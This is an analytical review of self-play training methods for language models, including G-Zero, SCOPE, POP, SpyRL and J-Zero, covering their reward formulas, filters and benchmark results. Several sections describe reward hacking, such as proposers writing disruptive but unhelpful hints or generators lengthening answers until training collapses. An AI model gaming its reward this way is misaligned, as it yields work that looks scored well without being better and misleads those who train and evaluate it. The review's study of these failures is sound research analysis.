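G-Zero needs no reference answer. Huang and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on R-Zero, have the proposer write a hint along with each request. They then measure how much the hint changes the generator's opinion of an answer that it wrote without the hint:

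$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_t - \ell_t^{\,\text{hint}}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the unhinted answer, and $\ell_t$ is the log-probability that the generator assigns to token $t$ of that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The term $\ell_t^{\,\text{hint}}$ is the log-probability of the same token when the hint follows the request in the prompt. Hint-δ is positive when the hint makes the original answer less probable.

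Suppose an answer has four tokens with log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.9, −0.4 and −0.5, which average −0.5. With the hint in the prompt, the same tokens have log-probabilities of −0.3, −1.6, −0.6 and −0.7, which average −0.8. Then δ is −0.5 − (−0.8) = 0.3. The hint lowers the geometric mean of the token probabilities from about 61% to 45%.

The proposer's reward is δ minus two penalties. The first is 0.03 for every 100 characters in the hint beyond the first 200, because a long hint could shift the generator's probabilities through its length alone. The second discourages repetition. A program groups questions that share much of their wording, and the penalty for each question is the fraction of the batch in its group. If the hint in the example is 300 characters long and the question belongs to a group of ten in a batch of 100, the reward is 0.3 − 0.03 − 0.10 = 0.17. Output that lacks a question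 or a hint gets −1, minus any penalty for repetition.

Actual values of δ are much smaller than in this example. Among the pairs that Huang and colleagues kept for training in the first round, the mean δ ranged from 0.040 for coding requests to 0.060 for writing. At that scale, going 100 characters over the limit would cancel at least half of δ.

Dividing by $T$ stops the proposer from raising its reward just by writing tasks that need long answers. In a pool of 1,824 samples, longer answers tended to have lower δ, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that averaging removed the length bias, but so strong a negative correlation suggests a bias toward short answers. A plausible reason is that the later parts of a long answer are easier to predict. For example, after the first paragraph of a letter, the rest is fairly predictable with or without the hint.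 The proposer might then raise its reward by writing tasks that take only a few words to answer.

### The case for Hint-δ

Unlike R-Zero's vote, Hint-δ can reward some letter-writing requests more than others, because it doesn't depend on any two answers matching. Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only if the request is hard for the generator and the hint supplies something the generator lacked. If the generator would have written a short, grateful resignation letter anyway, a hint to be brief and grateful changes little, and δ is near zero. A vague hint such as "write it well" should also change little.

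Unlike a frozen judge, the reward also changes with the generator. Once the generator has learned to thank its manager for specific things, a hint to do so no longer shifts its probabilities, so the proposer has to suggest something the generator doesn't yet do.

The best argument for G-Zero may be that its generator has no score to exploit. Only the proposer trains on δ. The generator learns from preference pairs in which the hinted answer is always preferred, whatever either answer contains. In the judge-based loop that Zhou audited, wrong answers spread because they looked convincing. G-Zero doesn't evaluate the answers, so looking convincing gives a wrong answer no advantage. If reward hacking occurs, it should come from the proposer, which could learn to write hints that have a large effect but don't help.

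### One round of training

The proposer and the generator start from the same base model. In the first half of each round, the generator stays frozen. The proposer writes groups of requests with hints, the generator answers each request without its hint, and GRPO trains the proposer on the resulting rewards.

In the second half, the proposer, now frozen, writes a new pool of requests and hints. Huang and colleagues' instructions to the proposer include an example request for a resignation email from someone who is leaving for a competitor after four years. The example hint recommends giving thanks for specific experiences, keeping the reason for leaving brief, and offering concrete help with the transition. For each request in the pool, the generator writes one answer with the hint and one without.

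A filter computes δ again for these new answers and keeps the half of the pool with the lowest values. Further checks remove pairs with obvious defects, such as a hinted answer more than 2.5 times as long as the unhinted one. In the first round on Qwen3-8B-Base, this left 730 pairs for training.

The generator then trains on these pairs with DPO, with the hinted answer as chosen and the unhinted answer as rejected. The training prompt contains only the request, so the generator learns to write without a hint the kind of answer it previously wrote with one. This version of DPO divides each answer's score by its length in tokens, which keeps long answers from dominating the updates.

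*SPADE* (2026) groups G-Zero with self-distillation methods, in which a model learns from its own outputs, because all the supervision comes from one model answering with and without hints. The hints also come from a copy of that model, so they can contain only information the copy already had or could work out.

### Why the filter keeps the lowest values

The proposer's reward rises with δ, but the filter discards the half of its output with the highest δ. Huang and colleagues give several reasons for this. They argue that two answers of similar probability make a more instructive pair because the model has to learn a fine distinction. They also worry that a very high δ means the hinted answer is far from anything the generator would normally write, so training on it could make the model unstable. Finally, a hint may have a large effect because it gives away the answer, in which case the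 generator learns the hint's content rather than a better way to approach such requests.

The first reason is doubtful because every pair starts DPO training with the same weight of ½, whatever its δ. Also, δ compares the probability of one answer in two contexts, so it doesn't measure how similar the two answers are in quality. The concerns about instability and leaked answers are more plausible.

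Huang and colleagues tested the filter by training the Qwen model on different parts of the first-round pool. AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and the AlpacaEval scores are win rates adjusted for length.

| Pairs kept, by percentile of δ | AlpacaEval | IFEval | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.94 | 52.78 | 8.81 | 33.95 |
| 0–50 (G-Zero's choice) | 9.07 | 53.03 | 11.78 | 34.96 |
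| 20–80 | 9.07 | 51.82 | 12.54 | 34.40 |
| 50–100 | 9.68 | 51.97 | 10.37 | 34.04 |
| 0–100 (no filter) | 9.10 | 53.08 | 10.58 | 34.65 |

The average covers seven scores, four of which are IFEval marked in different ways, so instruction following accounts for more than half of it. All four versions beat the starting model, by between 0.09 and 1.01 points. Training on everything gives a gain of 0.70, so the filter adds only 0.31. The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary, so differences this small could be chance. Huang and colleagues call the lower half the most balanced choice, not a clear winner.

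The upper half of pairs by δ did worst on average, although it had the highest AlpacaEval score. The proposer therefore gets the largest reward for the pairs that seem to help the generator least overall.

The filter also has no fixed cut-off. It always keeps half of the proposer's hints, so if all the hints become more disruptive, the retained half does too. The median δ rose from the first round to the second. Huang and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which a stronger generator forces the proposer to write more sophisticated hints. But the proposer had also been trained for another round to maximize δ, so the median could have risen simply because the proposer learned to write more disruptive hints.

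The experiment does not show whether training the proposer on δ matters, because every version in the table used the same trained proposer. In Absolute Zero, a proposer that was only prompted gave most of the benefit. Comparing G-Zero's trained proposer with one that was only prompted would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training the generator to write as if it had received a hint.

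### Results after two rounds

Huang and colleagues tested G-Zero on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no instruction tuning, and on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows their results, with the four IFEval scores averaged into one column.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.94 | 52.78 | 10.42 | 7.19 | 33.95 |
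| + R-Zero | 8.04 | 47.96 | 14.92 | 13.34 | 32.59 |
| + G-Zero, round 1 | 9.07 | 53.03 | 12.19 | 11.36 | 34.96 |
| + G-Zero, round 2 | 8.47 | 54.00 | 11.15 | 12.40 | 35.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.12 | 67.23 | 5.94 | 0.42 | 42.77 |
| + R-Zero | 21.74 | 64.77 | 5.07 | 0.34 | 40.89 |
| + G-Zero, round 1 | 23.88 | 67.57 | 6.35 | 1.04 | 43.08 |
| + G-Zero, round 2 | 27.86 | 68.01 | 6.77 | 0.63 | 43.90 |

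Qwen's average rose by 1.48 points and Llama's by 1.13. R-Zero improved Qwen's mathematics more than G-Zero did, but it made both models worse at following instructions and at general conversation. G-Zero largely avoided this trade-off.

About half of each average gain comes from a single benchmark, a different one for each model. Qwen gained 5.21 points on AIME 2025, while its score on AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test here, fell from 8.94 to 8.47. Llama gained 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, all of it in the second round, and almost nothing on AIME 2025. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so G-Zero trains without a judge but was still evaluated with one on open-ended quality.

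The mathematics gain is surprising, since only about 70 of the 730 first-round training pairs (9.6%) were about mathematics. Advice made up 30%, writing 17%, and miscellaneous requests 24%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the generator learned to organize its thinking on open-ended tasks and transferred this to mathematics. They may be right, but 70 mathematics pairs may also be enough to produce the gain. Training on only the first 100 pairs of all kinds raised the AIME average by 1.24 points, more than 40% of the gain from the full set. A run without the mathematics and coding pairs would test transfer much better.

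Two rounds are also too few to show that the process can continue. *J-Zero*, which used G-Zero as a baseline, reports that its baselines got worse after two rounds.

### A large change need not be an improvement

Suppose the proposer asks for a resignation letter and adds the hint "answer in verse". The generator's original letter was in prose, which is very improbable after that hint, so δ is large even though the request was easy and the hint supplied no missing knowledge. If the pair reaches the training set, DPO will train the generator to write resignation letters in verse.

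This follows from the formula for δ. Without the division by length, the average of δ over many unhinted answers is the KL divergence between the generator's answer distributions without and with the hint. This divergence doesn't measure which answers are better. The calculation of δ also leaves out the hinted answer, which DPO trains the generator to prefer.

The filter would probably remove the verse letter, because its δ would be among the highest in the pool. But it would keep a hint that made the letter slightly worse, for example by suggesting a somewhat colder tone, because it limits only the size of the change.

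Averaging over tokens can also make a valuable correction look unimportant. In a 200-token explanation of inflation with one wrong figure, a good hint might lower the log-probability of that figure by 4, making it about 55 times less probable, and leave everything else unchanged. Then δ is 4/200, or 0.02. A hint to sound more cheerful might lower every token's log-probability by 0.1, which gives a δ of 0.1. The proposer would get five times as much reward for the cheerfulness hint as for the correction.

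The best evidence that the size of the change is still informative comes from Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They gave a copy of a model extra information about a task, such as a record of a successful attempt, and trained the original to match the copy's token probabilities. Before training, they measured how far the information shifted the probabilities of the model's own tokens. Their measure is nearly the same as Hint-δ but counts shifts in both directions as positive. They compared 16 kinds of information, using three models and three benchmarks that require acting over many steps.

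In eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, larger shifts were correlated with better results after training, with coefficients between 0.65 and 0.95. In the ninth, the correlation was −0.84, perhaps because the model was already good at the task and the large shifts overwrote useful behavior. The strong positive correlations support the idea that a model learns little from information that has little effect on it.

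But almost all the information in that comparison drew on successful attempts by stronger models, so it was likely to help even before anyone measured the shift. When Zou and colleagues used the model's own attempts instead, failed attempts caused larger shifts than successful ones and were far worse for training. A large shift seems a good sign when there is already reason to trust the information, but in G-Zero the hint comes from a model that may be wrong, and no one has checked it.

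Zou and colleagues also tried a measure that depends on where the shift occurs. It is high when the information lowers the probability of the model's mistakes more than that of comparable steps. This measure correlated positively with the results in all nine cases, though in one the correlation was only 0.10. But it needs a judge to find the mistakes, so using it in G-Zero would bring back the judge that G-Zero was designed to remove.

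The harm that added text can do is easier to see in mathematics, because the answers can be checked. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, cut off incorrect solutions shortly after the first error and had a model continue them. A 4B Qwen3 model recovered from the error 66% of the time with only the problem in its prompt, 88.5% of the time when it also saw a correct worked solution, and 51% of the time when it instead saw the solution to a different problem. The 1.7B and 8B models showed the same pattern.

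They also measured how much a correct solution changed the model's token probabilities. The change was almost twice as large for answers the model wrote in its extended reasoning mode as for answers it wrote without that mode, but training on the answers written without it produced the largest lasting gains. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends against choosing extra context to maximize the initial divergence. G-Zero's proposer is trained to do something close to this maximization.

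### What keeps the hints helpful

If δ can't distinguish a good hint from a bad one, the proposer's prompt most likely explains why G-Zero's models improved. Huang and colleagues tell the proposer to write a challenging request that a real user might make and a hint that leads to a noticeably better response. The hint should guide the approach, for instance through tone or structure, but "must not give away the full answer". A capable model that follows these instructions will mostly write sensible hints, and an answer that follows sensible advice will usually be better than one written without it. If so, δ only has to select the hints that change the answer, and doesn't have to measure their quality, because most of them are already good.

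That is a reasonable design, but it relies on human judgement that is easy to overlook. Although no judge scores each answer in G-Zero, people decided in advance what kind of advice should count as good. The resignation example in the prompt reflects a view about what makes such a letter tactful. The prompt also lists the types of task to draw on, and limits reasoning, mathematics or logic to about one request in six. So the small share of mathematics in the training pool comes partly from Huang and colleagues' instructions, rather than from the proposer discovering where the generator was weak. The generator has also already learned from human text what a warm or concise letter looks like.

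A prompt's clear advantage over a judge is that the generator can't exploit it to raise its reward. But nothing enforces the prompt during training. The reward depends on δ and doesn't fall when a hint violates the instruction to be helpful. Huang and colleagues also omit GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the proposer's initial tendency to write helpful hints could weaken as training continues.

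The other safeguards wouldn't prevent this. "Answer in verse" is well under 200 characters, so the length penalty doesn't apply. The repetition penalty compares only the questions, so the proposer could attach the same hint to every request in a batch without losing any reward. The final checks discard hinted answers that are very short, extremely long or highly repetitive, and those that begin by copying the request or contain stray formatting. A resignation letter in competent verse would pass all these checks, and so would a well-organized letter that followed bad advice.

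People could find out how often this happens fairly easily by comparing the two answers in a sample of the 730 pairs without knowing which one was written with a hint. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison, and their theorem assumes that incorrect labels do little damage instead of showing that they are rare. If the hinted answer won 90% of the time, the prompt and the filter would be working, at least for the first round, but if it won only 55%, nearly half of the pairs would train the generator to prefer the worse answer.

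## The view that hidden information can stand in for an outside judge

Several self-play systems give one component material that the generator can't see, so that a judge no more capable than the generator can still notice what an answer lacks. Similarly, someone who couldn't answer an exam question from memory can often mark other people's answers with the textbook open.

Unlike G-Zero's hints, a document can contain facts that no copy of the model knows. But it helps a judge only with questions the document can answer. With an employment contract at hand, a weak judge can check whether a resignation letter gives the right notice period, but the contract won't help it decide whether the letter is tactful.

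### How SCOPE works

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) initializes a proposer, a generator and a judge from the same instruction-tuned model. It trains the proposer and the generator with GRPO and keeps the judge frozen.

The proposer receives a Wikipedia article and one of four task types: long-form question answering, summarization, planning, or formal writing such as essays and reports. It runs one to three searches for related material, then writes a task that should require facts from every search. The judge reads the task and the documents and writes a rubric of three to five one-sentence criteria. The generator gets only the task, but it can search Wikipedia several times before it answers. The judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the rubric score is the fraction met.

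One source article describes the *El Faro*, a cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015. A first-round proposer asked which hurricane it was and how many of the crew died, both of which are in the article. A third-round proposer had also retrieved the findings of the accident investigators, who blamed the captain's decision to sail and the company's poor safety management. It asked whether the sinking was an unavoidable result of the storm or a preventable failure, and the generator has to find the investigation itself to answer.

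When the judge marks an answer, its prompt contains the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document. The hidden information can therefore affect the marking only through the rubric, and an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the generator's reward. But the judge writes the rubric before it sees any answer, so a persuasive answer can't influence the criteria. Zhou suggested a similar remedy for anchoring on open-ended tasks.

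### The difficulty reward, the quality gates and the length penalty

The proposer's main reward uses R-Zero's formula but replaces agreement with the generator's average rubric score over eight attempts, so the reward is highest when that average is 0.5. Before the generator trains, a filter discards tasks with an average score below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Kwan and colleagues justify the peak in the proposer's reward at an average score of one half by noting that scores between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ have a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$. The variance equals this limit when answers are simply right or wrong, but it can be much lower for rubric scores. For example, if every attempt meets the same two of a rubric's four criteria, the average score is one half and the proposer receives the maximum reward. But because every attempt has the same score, the rubric provides no signal for GRPO to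 favor one answer over another.

The proposer can earn the difficulty reward only for tasks that pass two *quality gates*. The judge checks that each task identifies its people, places and works clearly enough for someone to search for them, and that it relates to the source document.

A length penalty lowers the generator's rubric score on long answers, because judges tend to score longer answers higher. Answers of up to 1,024 tokens keep their full score. Beyond that, a multiplier falls smoothly from 1 to 0.05 at 2,048 tokens. At 1,536 tokens it is 0.525, so a rubric score of 0.8 becomes 0.42. The generator also earns smaller rewards for following the required format and for using up to three searches.

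### Results on three models

Kwan and colleagues trained three models for three rounds, with 20 GRPO steps per role in each round. They tested the models on eight open-ended benchmarks covering research reports, scholarly questions, research planning, health advice, everyday requests and creative writing. GPT-5.4-mini judged the outputs. The last column shows the results when they instead trained each model on about 9,000 curated prompts.

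| Model | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

The curated prompts came with rubrics from much stronger models, but the same frozen judge graded the answers in both kinds of training. The comparison therefore shows that tasks and rubrics written by a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model can be about as useful as curated ones. It doesn't show how either kind of training would compare with training under a better judge.

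Part of the improvement comes from learning to use the search tool. Kwan and colleagues note that the round 1 model is the first to have learned the format for multi-turn search. Round 1 produced 6.5 points of Qwen2.5-7B's 10.4-point gain. The later rounds added 3.9 points for that model, 3.4 for Qwen3-8B and 2.7 for OLMo-3-7B. These later gains are probably a fairer measure of what self-play contributed.

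The gains were largest on tasks that require the generator to find facts. They averaged 11.1 points on research reports and scholarly questions, compared with 3.0 on health advice and everyday requests. The models also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on seven sets of short factual questions, although SCOPE did not train them on such questions. Those questions have reference answers, so this result depends much less on the judge's subjective scoring.

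To measure the gains from searching and writing separately, Kwan and colleagues paired the first- and third-round versions of Qwen3-8B, using one to search and the other to write the answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the newer searcher added 3.6 points and the newer writer added 0.9. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the newer searcher added 0.4 points and the newer writer added 1.3. So the writer also learned to use the same evidence better, though the effect on health advice was small.

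The most surprising gain is in creative writing, since SCOPE has no creative writing tasks. Training with SCOPE raised Qwen3-8B's score from 24.9 to 28.4, while training on the curated prompts lowered it to 21.0. But when Kwan and colleagues removed the formal writing tasks from SCOPE, the score fell to 20.3. Practice at writing essays and reports seems to explain the gain better than a general benefit from recovering hidden facts.

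### What happens without each part

Kwan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen3-8B. When they froze the proposer after the first round, the final score was 40.5 instead of 43.1. The tasks became too easy for the generator, and its average rubric score during training rose to 0.71, while it stayed close to 0.5 when the proposer kept training. This experiment shows that the proposer should keep adapting, but it doesn't show how much better a trained proposer is than one that has only been prompted, because the frozen proposer had already had one round of training.

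Without the quality gates, the score fell to 37.4, slightly below the untrained model's 37.7. The proposer had drifted toward generic tasks that didn't use the source document but still produced middling rubric scores, which were enough to earn the difficulty reward. Removing the length penalty was worse, with a final score of 32.8. The generator shortened its reasoning to make room for longer and longer answers until training collapsed.

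Both versions stayed close to the full method through round 2 and failed only in round 3. An experiment that stops after two rounds, as G-Zero's did, could miss this kind of reward hacking. Kwan and colleagues ran the full method for six rounds. Its score kept rising, to 44.8, but the gain per round shrank from about 2 points to 0.4.

They also varied the size of the judge separately for marking and for writing rubrics. Marking with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points. Writing the rubrics with a 4B model instead of an 8B one lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using a 32B model raised it by 0.5.

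The rubrics suggest why. One task asked for a summary of a businessman's plans for an arena and a basketball team in Bellevue, Washington. The 4B model's criteria included identifying "key events and motivations", which almost any answer on the topic would satisfy. The 8B model's criteria required details that a small model can easily check for, namely the $150 million arena project, the 2001 proposal and the purchase of the team for $125,000 in 2003.

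Dash and colleagues had found that a generator could learn nothing from a weak marker even with good rubrics, so SCOPE's result may depend on how concrete its criteria are. The test also covered only one round of generator training, which gives the generator little time to discover a weak marker's mistakes.

### Two conditions for hidden information to help

Kwan and colleagues give two conditions for the loop to keep supplying something to learn. They state both in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

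The mutual information between the task and the document must be above zero, so the task has to depend on the document the proposer read. The quality gates are meant to exclude tasks like "Write an essay about leadership", which fails this requirement because it could have come from almost any article.

The rubric must also depend on the document in ways that the task doesn't reveal. Formally, the mutual information between rubric and document, conditional on the task, must be above zero. If the rubric only restates the task, as the 4B model's often did, the judge gains nothing from reading the document. As the generator gets better at finding what the rubrics require, it learns less from the current tasks, so the proposer has to keep writing new ones.

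These conditions are easy to meet and don't guarantee that the generator learns anything useful. A rubric that required the number of parking spaces at the arena would satisfy both, even though a summary would be just as good without it. The conditions also don't require that the generator can find the missing fact, and it can't learn to recover a fact that no search returns. Kwan and colleagues don't estimate either quantity, so the conditions explain the design but don't test it.

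### POP and a test of the hidden document

SCOPE's experiments leave out the most direct test of the idea, which would be to have the judge write its rubrics without the document. An earlier system, POP, came closer. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, used one model for every role and drew their documents from medical articles, book abstracts and general web text. (This is a different Huang from the first author of R-Zero and G-Zero.)

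The model reads a document and writes a question with a reference answer. It then answers the question up to 32 times without the document, writes a rubric using the document, and scores each answer from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their lengths differ by more than 100 words. The model trains on these pairs with DPO only once, so the proposer never adapts to the generator. The generator also can't search for information it lacks.

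The gains were modest but fairly consistent. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 26.7 to 29.6 on a sample of HealthBench, from 42.3 to 44.3 on creative writing and from 31.8 to 36.7 on IFEval. The instruction-tuned version gained between 0.8 and 3.7 points on these three tests and ArenaHard.

Huang and colleagues then removed the document from the rubric-writing step and compared the resulting rankings with those of a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. The rank correlation fell only from 0.34 to 0.33. GPT-4o-mini ranked the chosen answer at least as high as the rejected one in 82% of the preference pairs, down from 85%. The HealthBench score dropped from 29.6 to about 29, which is within the margin of error.

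So the hidden document contributed little to the marking. Most of the signal came from comparing the best few answers with the worst few, which even a judge that ranks 32 answers poorly can usually tell apart. Taking the document away from the proposer as well did more harm, which suggests that the documents were more useful as a source of varied questions than for marking.

This wasn't a clean test, however, because the reference answer stayed in the rubric writer's prompt. The model had written that answer while reading the document, so some of the hidden information was still available. In a separate check on HealthBench's own questions, the model had neither a document nor a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini, marking against rubrics written by medical experts, ranked the model's chosen answer at least as high as the rejected one in 79% of pairs. The questions and the standard of comparison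 were different, but much of the signal seems to remain without hidden information.

POP's rubrics may also have depended less on the document than SCOPE's did. The most common criteria for POP's medical questions were relevance, accuracy and clarity, and a judge can assess relevance and clarity without the document.

### In what sense SCOPE has no external judge

SCOPE still has a judge, because a language model marks every answer, and no program checks its verdicts. "No external judge" here means that nobody outside the loop, whether a person or a model stronger than the starting one, marks answers or writes rubrics during training.

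The method still depends a good deal on people. They wrote the Wikipedia articles, and Kwan and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions on what makes a good criterion and which tasks to reject. The document changes the kind of judgement the model has to make. The model needs only careful reading to decide whether an essay on the *El Faro* mentions the investigation's finding about the captain, while it would need knowledge and taste to decide whether the essay is good.

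The project page for SCOPE, also by Kwan and colleagues, goes further and lists "No supervision ceiling" among its conclusions. The evidence doesn't support this. The same frozen judge marked the answers in both cases, so matching the curated prompts is little evidence about a ceiling. The document can let the judge check more facts. For anything the document doesn't settle, such as whether an explanation would make sense to a beginner, the judge is still only as good as the starting model.

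### SpyRL: a game with a known answer

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning an open-ended task into a game to avoid having to judge quality. The program running the game hides a fact, so it can check any guess about that fact exactly. The paper's example, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy?

Five players, all using the same model, receive the same task, such as writing a story from a prompt. The program masks part of the input for one of them, the spy. According to the paper, it masks a continuous 20% for stories and summaries and 40% for mathematics, although the printed instructions for the story game tell the players that the spy has no prompt at all. All the players write, then read all five texts and vote on who the spy is.

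A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. Let $m_u$ be the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for ordinary player $j$, and $\bar m$ the average over the four ordinary players:

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_u - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_u - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

The constant $\beta$ weights the contest with the spy, and $\lambda$ weights the contest among the ordinary players. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two. Then $\bar m$ is 0.5 and the spy earns −2.5. The ordinary player with two votes earns 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three earn 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 each, so the five rewards add up to zero.

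Because the spy has a harder job, training subtracts each role's running average reward from the rewards it receives. Without this correction, Qwen3-4B scored lower on reasoning tests than the untrained model. Training also has to alternate between writing and voting. When Wang and colleagues trained both at once, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 68.2% to 53.1%, whereas alternating raised it to 79.5%.

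The results on writing are strong. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the untrained one 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. Their rankings are better evidence than a language model's preference, but only one student ranked each prompt, so the figures don't show how much people agreed. SpyRL, which uses no outside judge, also roughly matched training with an expensive one. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o, its stories won 48% to 49% of the time against those of a model trained on GPT-4o's own rubric scores.

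### A better text or a less conspicuous one

The voters' reward is exact because the rules fix who the spy is. The rules don't fix who deserves a vote, so the writers' reward consists of other models' opinions. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

In the game, a writer only has to avoid looking like the spy, the player with missing information. Suppose the task is a resignation letter and the spy can't see how long the employee has worked there or why they are leaving. The spy's letter will probably be vague, and the voters may notice. But a blunt letter and a tactful one that both include these details are equally good evidence that the writer saw the full request, so the game doesn't reward tact over bluntness. It might even discourage an unusual letter, since standing out from the other players is risky.

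The voters' instructions list five signs of a spy, including a shallow story, weak narrative craft and low creativity. These are quality criteria, so the voters become judges with a rubric that people wrote. Training the voters on the spy's true identity doesn't ensure that they keep using these criteria. If ordinary players often write dull stories, a voter that treats dullness as suspicious will lose reward and should learn to stop.

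Wang and colleagues report that players who received more votes had written worse texts, according to GPT-4o's rankings of 100 games per task. But the comparison includes the spy, who would be expected to attract votes and, with part of the input missing, to write a worse text. That could produce the correlation even if votes for the four ordinary players were unrelated to quality. Comparing only those four would be more informative.

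The students' rankings are the best evidence that the texts themselves improved. SpyRL's advantage was larger for novelty and emotion than for coherence and consistency, which would be unlikely if the writers had only learned to blend in. But the writers were also instructed to use fresh imagery and include a turning point, so training may have strengthened the model's tendency to follow those instructions.

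Removing the spy from the game limited MATH-500 accuracy to 71.6%, so hidden information clearly matters in mathematics. Wang and colleagues report no such test for writing. Running the story game with voting instructions that mention missing information but not quality would show how much of the improvement comes from the game and how much from its rubric.

### Synthesized games

A program can score the writers too if the whole task is a game with formal rules, but finding enough games is difficult. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write games, starting from three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting with hidden cards, and negotiating with private valuations. The template's code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see, and the model that writes a game can't change that code.

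A model from a different family then implements the same written rules without seeing the first version. If the two programs ever differ on who won, the game is rejected. This process produced 26 new games, which Li and colleagues expanded into hundreds of variants with different rules, sizes and notation.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on games that a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself raised its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model, a form of outside help that SCOPE and SpyRL don't use. With the amount of training data held fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised the average after imitation from 59.1 to 63.5.

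None of the 13 benchmarks tests open-ended writing, and better reasoning doesn't necessarily improve it. When Wang and colleagues trained SpyRL on mathematics alone, the model's stories won only 40.9% of comparisons with the untrained model's.

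## The view that the judge must be trained with the other models

A document can help a weak judge check facts, but a frozen judge doesn't get better at recognizing tact or clarity during training. Chu, Jeon and colleagues designed *J-Zero* to remove this limit by training the judge in the same loop as the proposer and the generator.

### How J-Zero trains three models

The proposer and the generator start from the same base model, either Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base. The judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters. It reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number, which the system converts to a score between 0 and 1.

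The proposer trains first in each round, for five GRPO steps, while the other two models stay frozen. It writes requests, the generator answers each one several times, and the proposer earns

$$\max(0,\ 1 - \bar r - c)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the judge's average score for the answers, and $c$ is a penalty for requests worded like others in the batch. If the answers average 0.7 and the penalty is 0.05, the proposer's reward is 0.25. Output without a properly marked request gets a reward of −1 or less.

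J-Zero's proposer, like the one in Kuba and colleagues' language self-play, gets a higher reward as its requests get harder, even if they become impossible. J-Zero relies on a filter to keep impossible requests away from the generator. Once the proposer is frozen, it writes a larger pool of requests, and the filter keeps those whose answers have the largest spread of scores. A request for an impossible submarine would bring the proposer a high reward, but the filter drops it if every answer gets the same low score. An erratic judge can also produce a large spread, which the filter doesn't distinguish from a spread caused by differences between the answers.

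The generator then trains on the remaining requests for 15 GRPO steps, with the judge's score as its reward. Finally, the judge trains for eight steps on preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

$J$ is the judge's raw output, $y^+$ is the answer labelled better, and $y^-$ is the other one. The loss is 0.31 if the judge scores $y^+$ at 2 and $y^-$ at 1. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes them toward the labelled order. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so this training doesn't reward leniency, unlike the shared-weight training that led to always-yes collapse.

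### Where the labels come from

Self-Rewarding Language Models had the model score the answers itself and labelled the one with the highest score as better. A judge trained on such labels would learn to repeat its existing preferences. J-Zero instead ranks the two answers in each pair by how the models produced them.

In a *role-asymmetry pair*, the generator and the proposer answer the same request, and the generator's answer is labeled "better" because the generator was trained to answer requests well. The proposer was trained only to make them difficult.

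A *subtask-amplification pair* consists of two answers to the same request. For the first, the proposer splits the request into three to five smaller tasks, the generator answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. The generator writes the second in a single attempt. The first answer gets the "better" label. For a resignation letter, the subtasks might be choosing what to thank the manager for, wording the reason for leaving, and planning the handover. The idea comes from *iterated amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise difficult work by dividing it into parts that a weaker agent can do reliably.

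The judge trains on equal numbers of role-asymmetry pairs and subtask-amplification pairs. The first contain answers that should be worse than the generator's current ones, and the second contain answers that should be better. The labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, so they can contradict its mistaken preferences.

### Ten rounds of training

The table compares J-Zero with reruns of R-Zero and G-Zero. The verifiable average covers mathematics, general reasoning and IFEval. The open-ended average covers AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a creative writing benchmark. Language models score all three open-ended benchmarks.

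| Method | 4B, verifiable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, verifiable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
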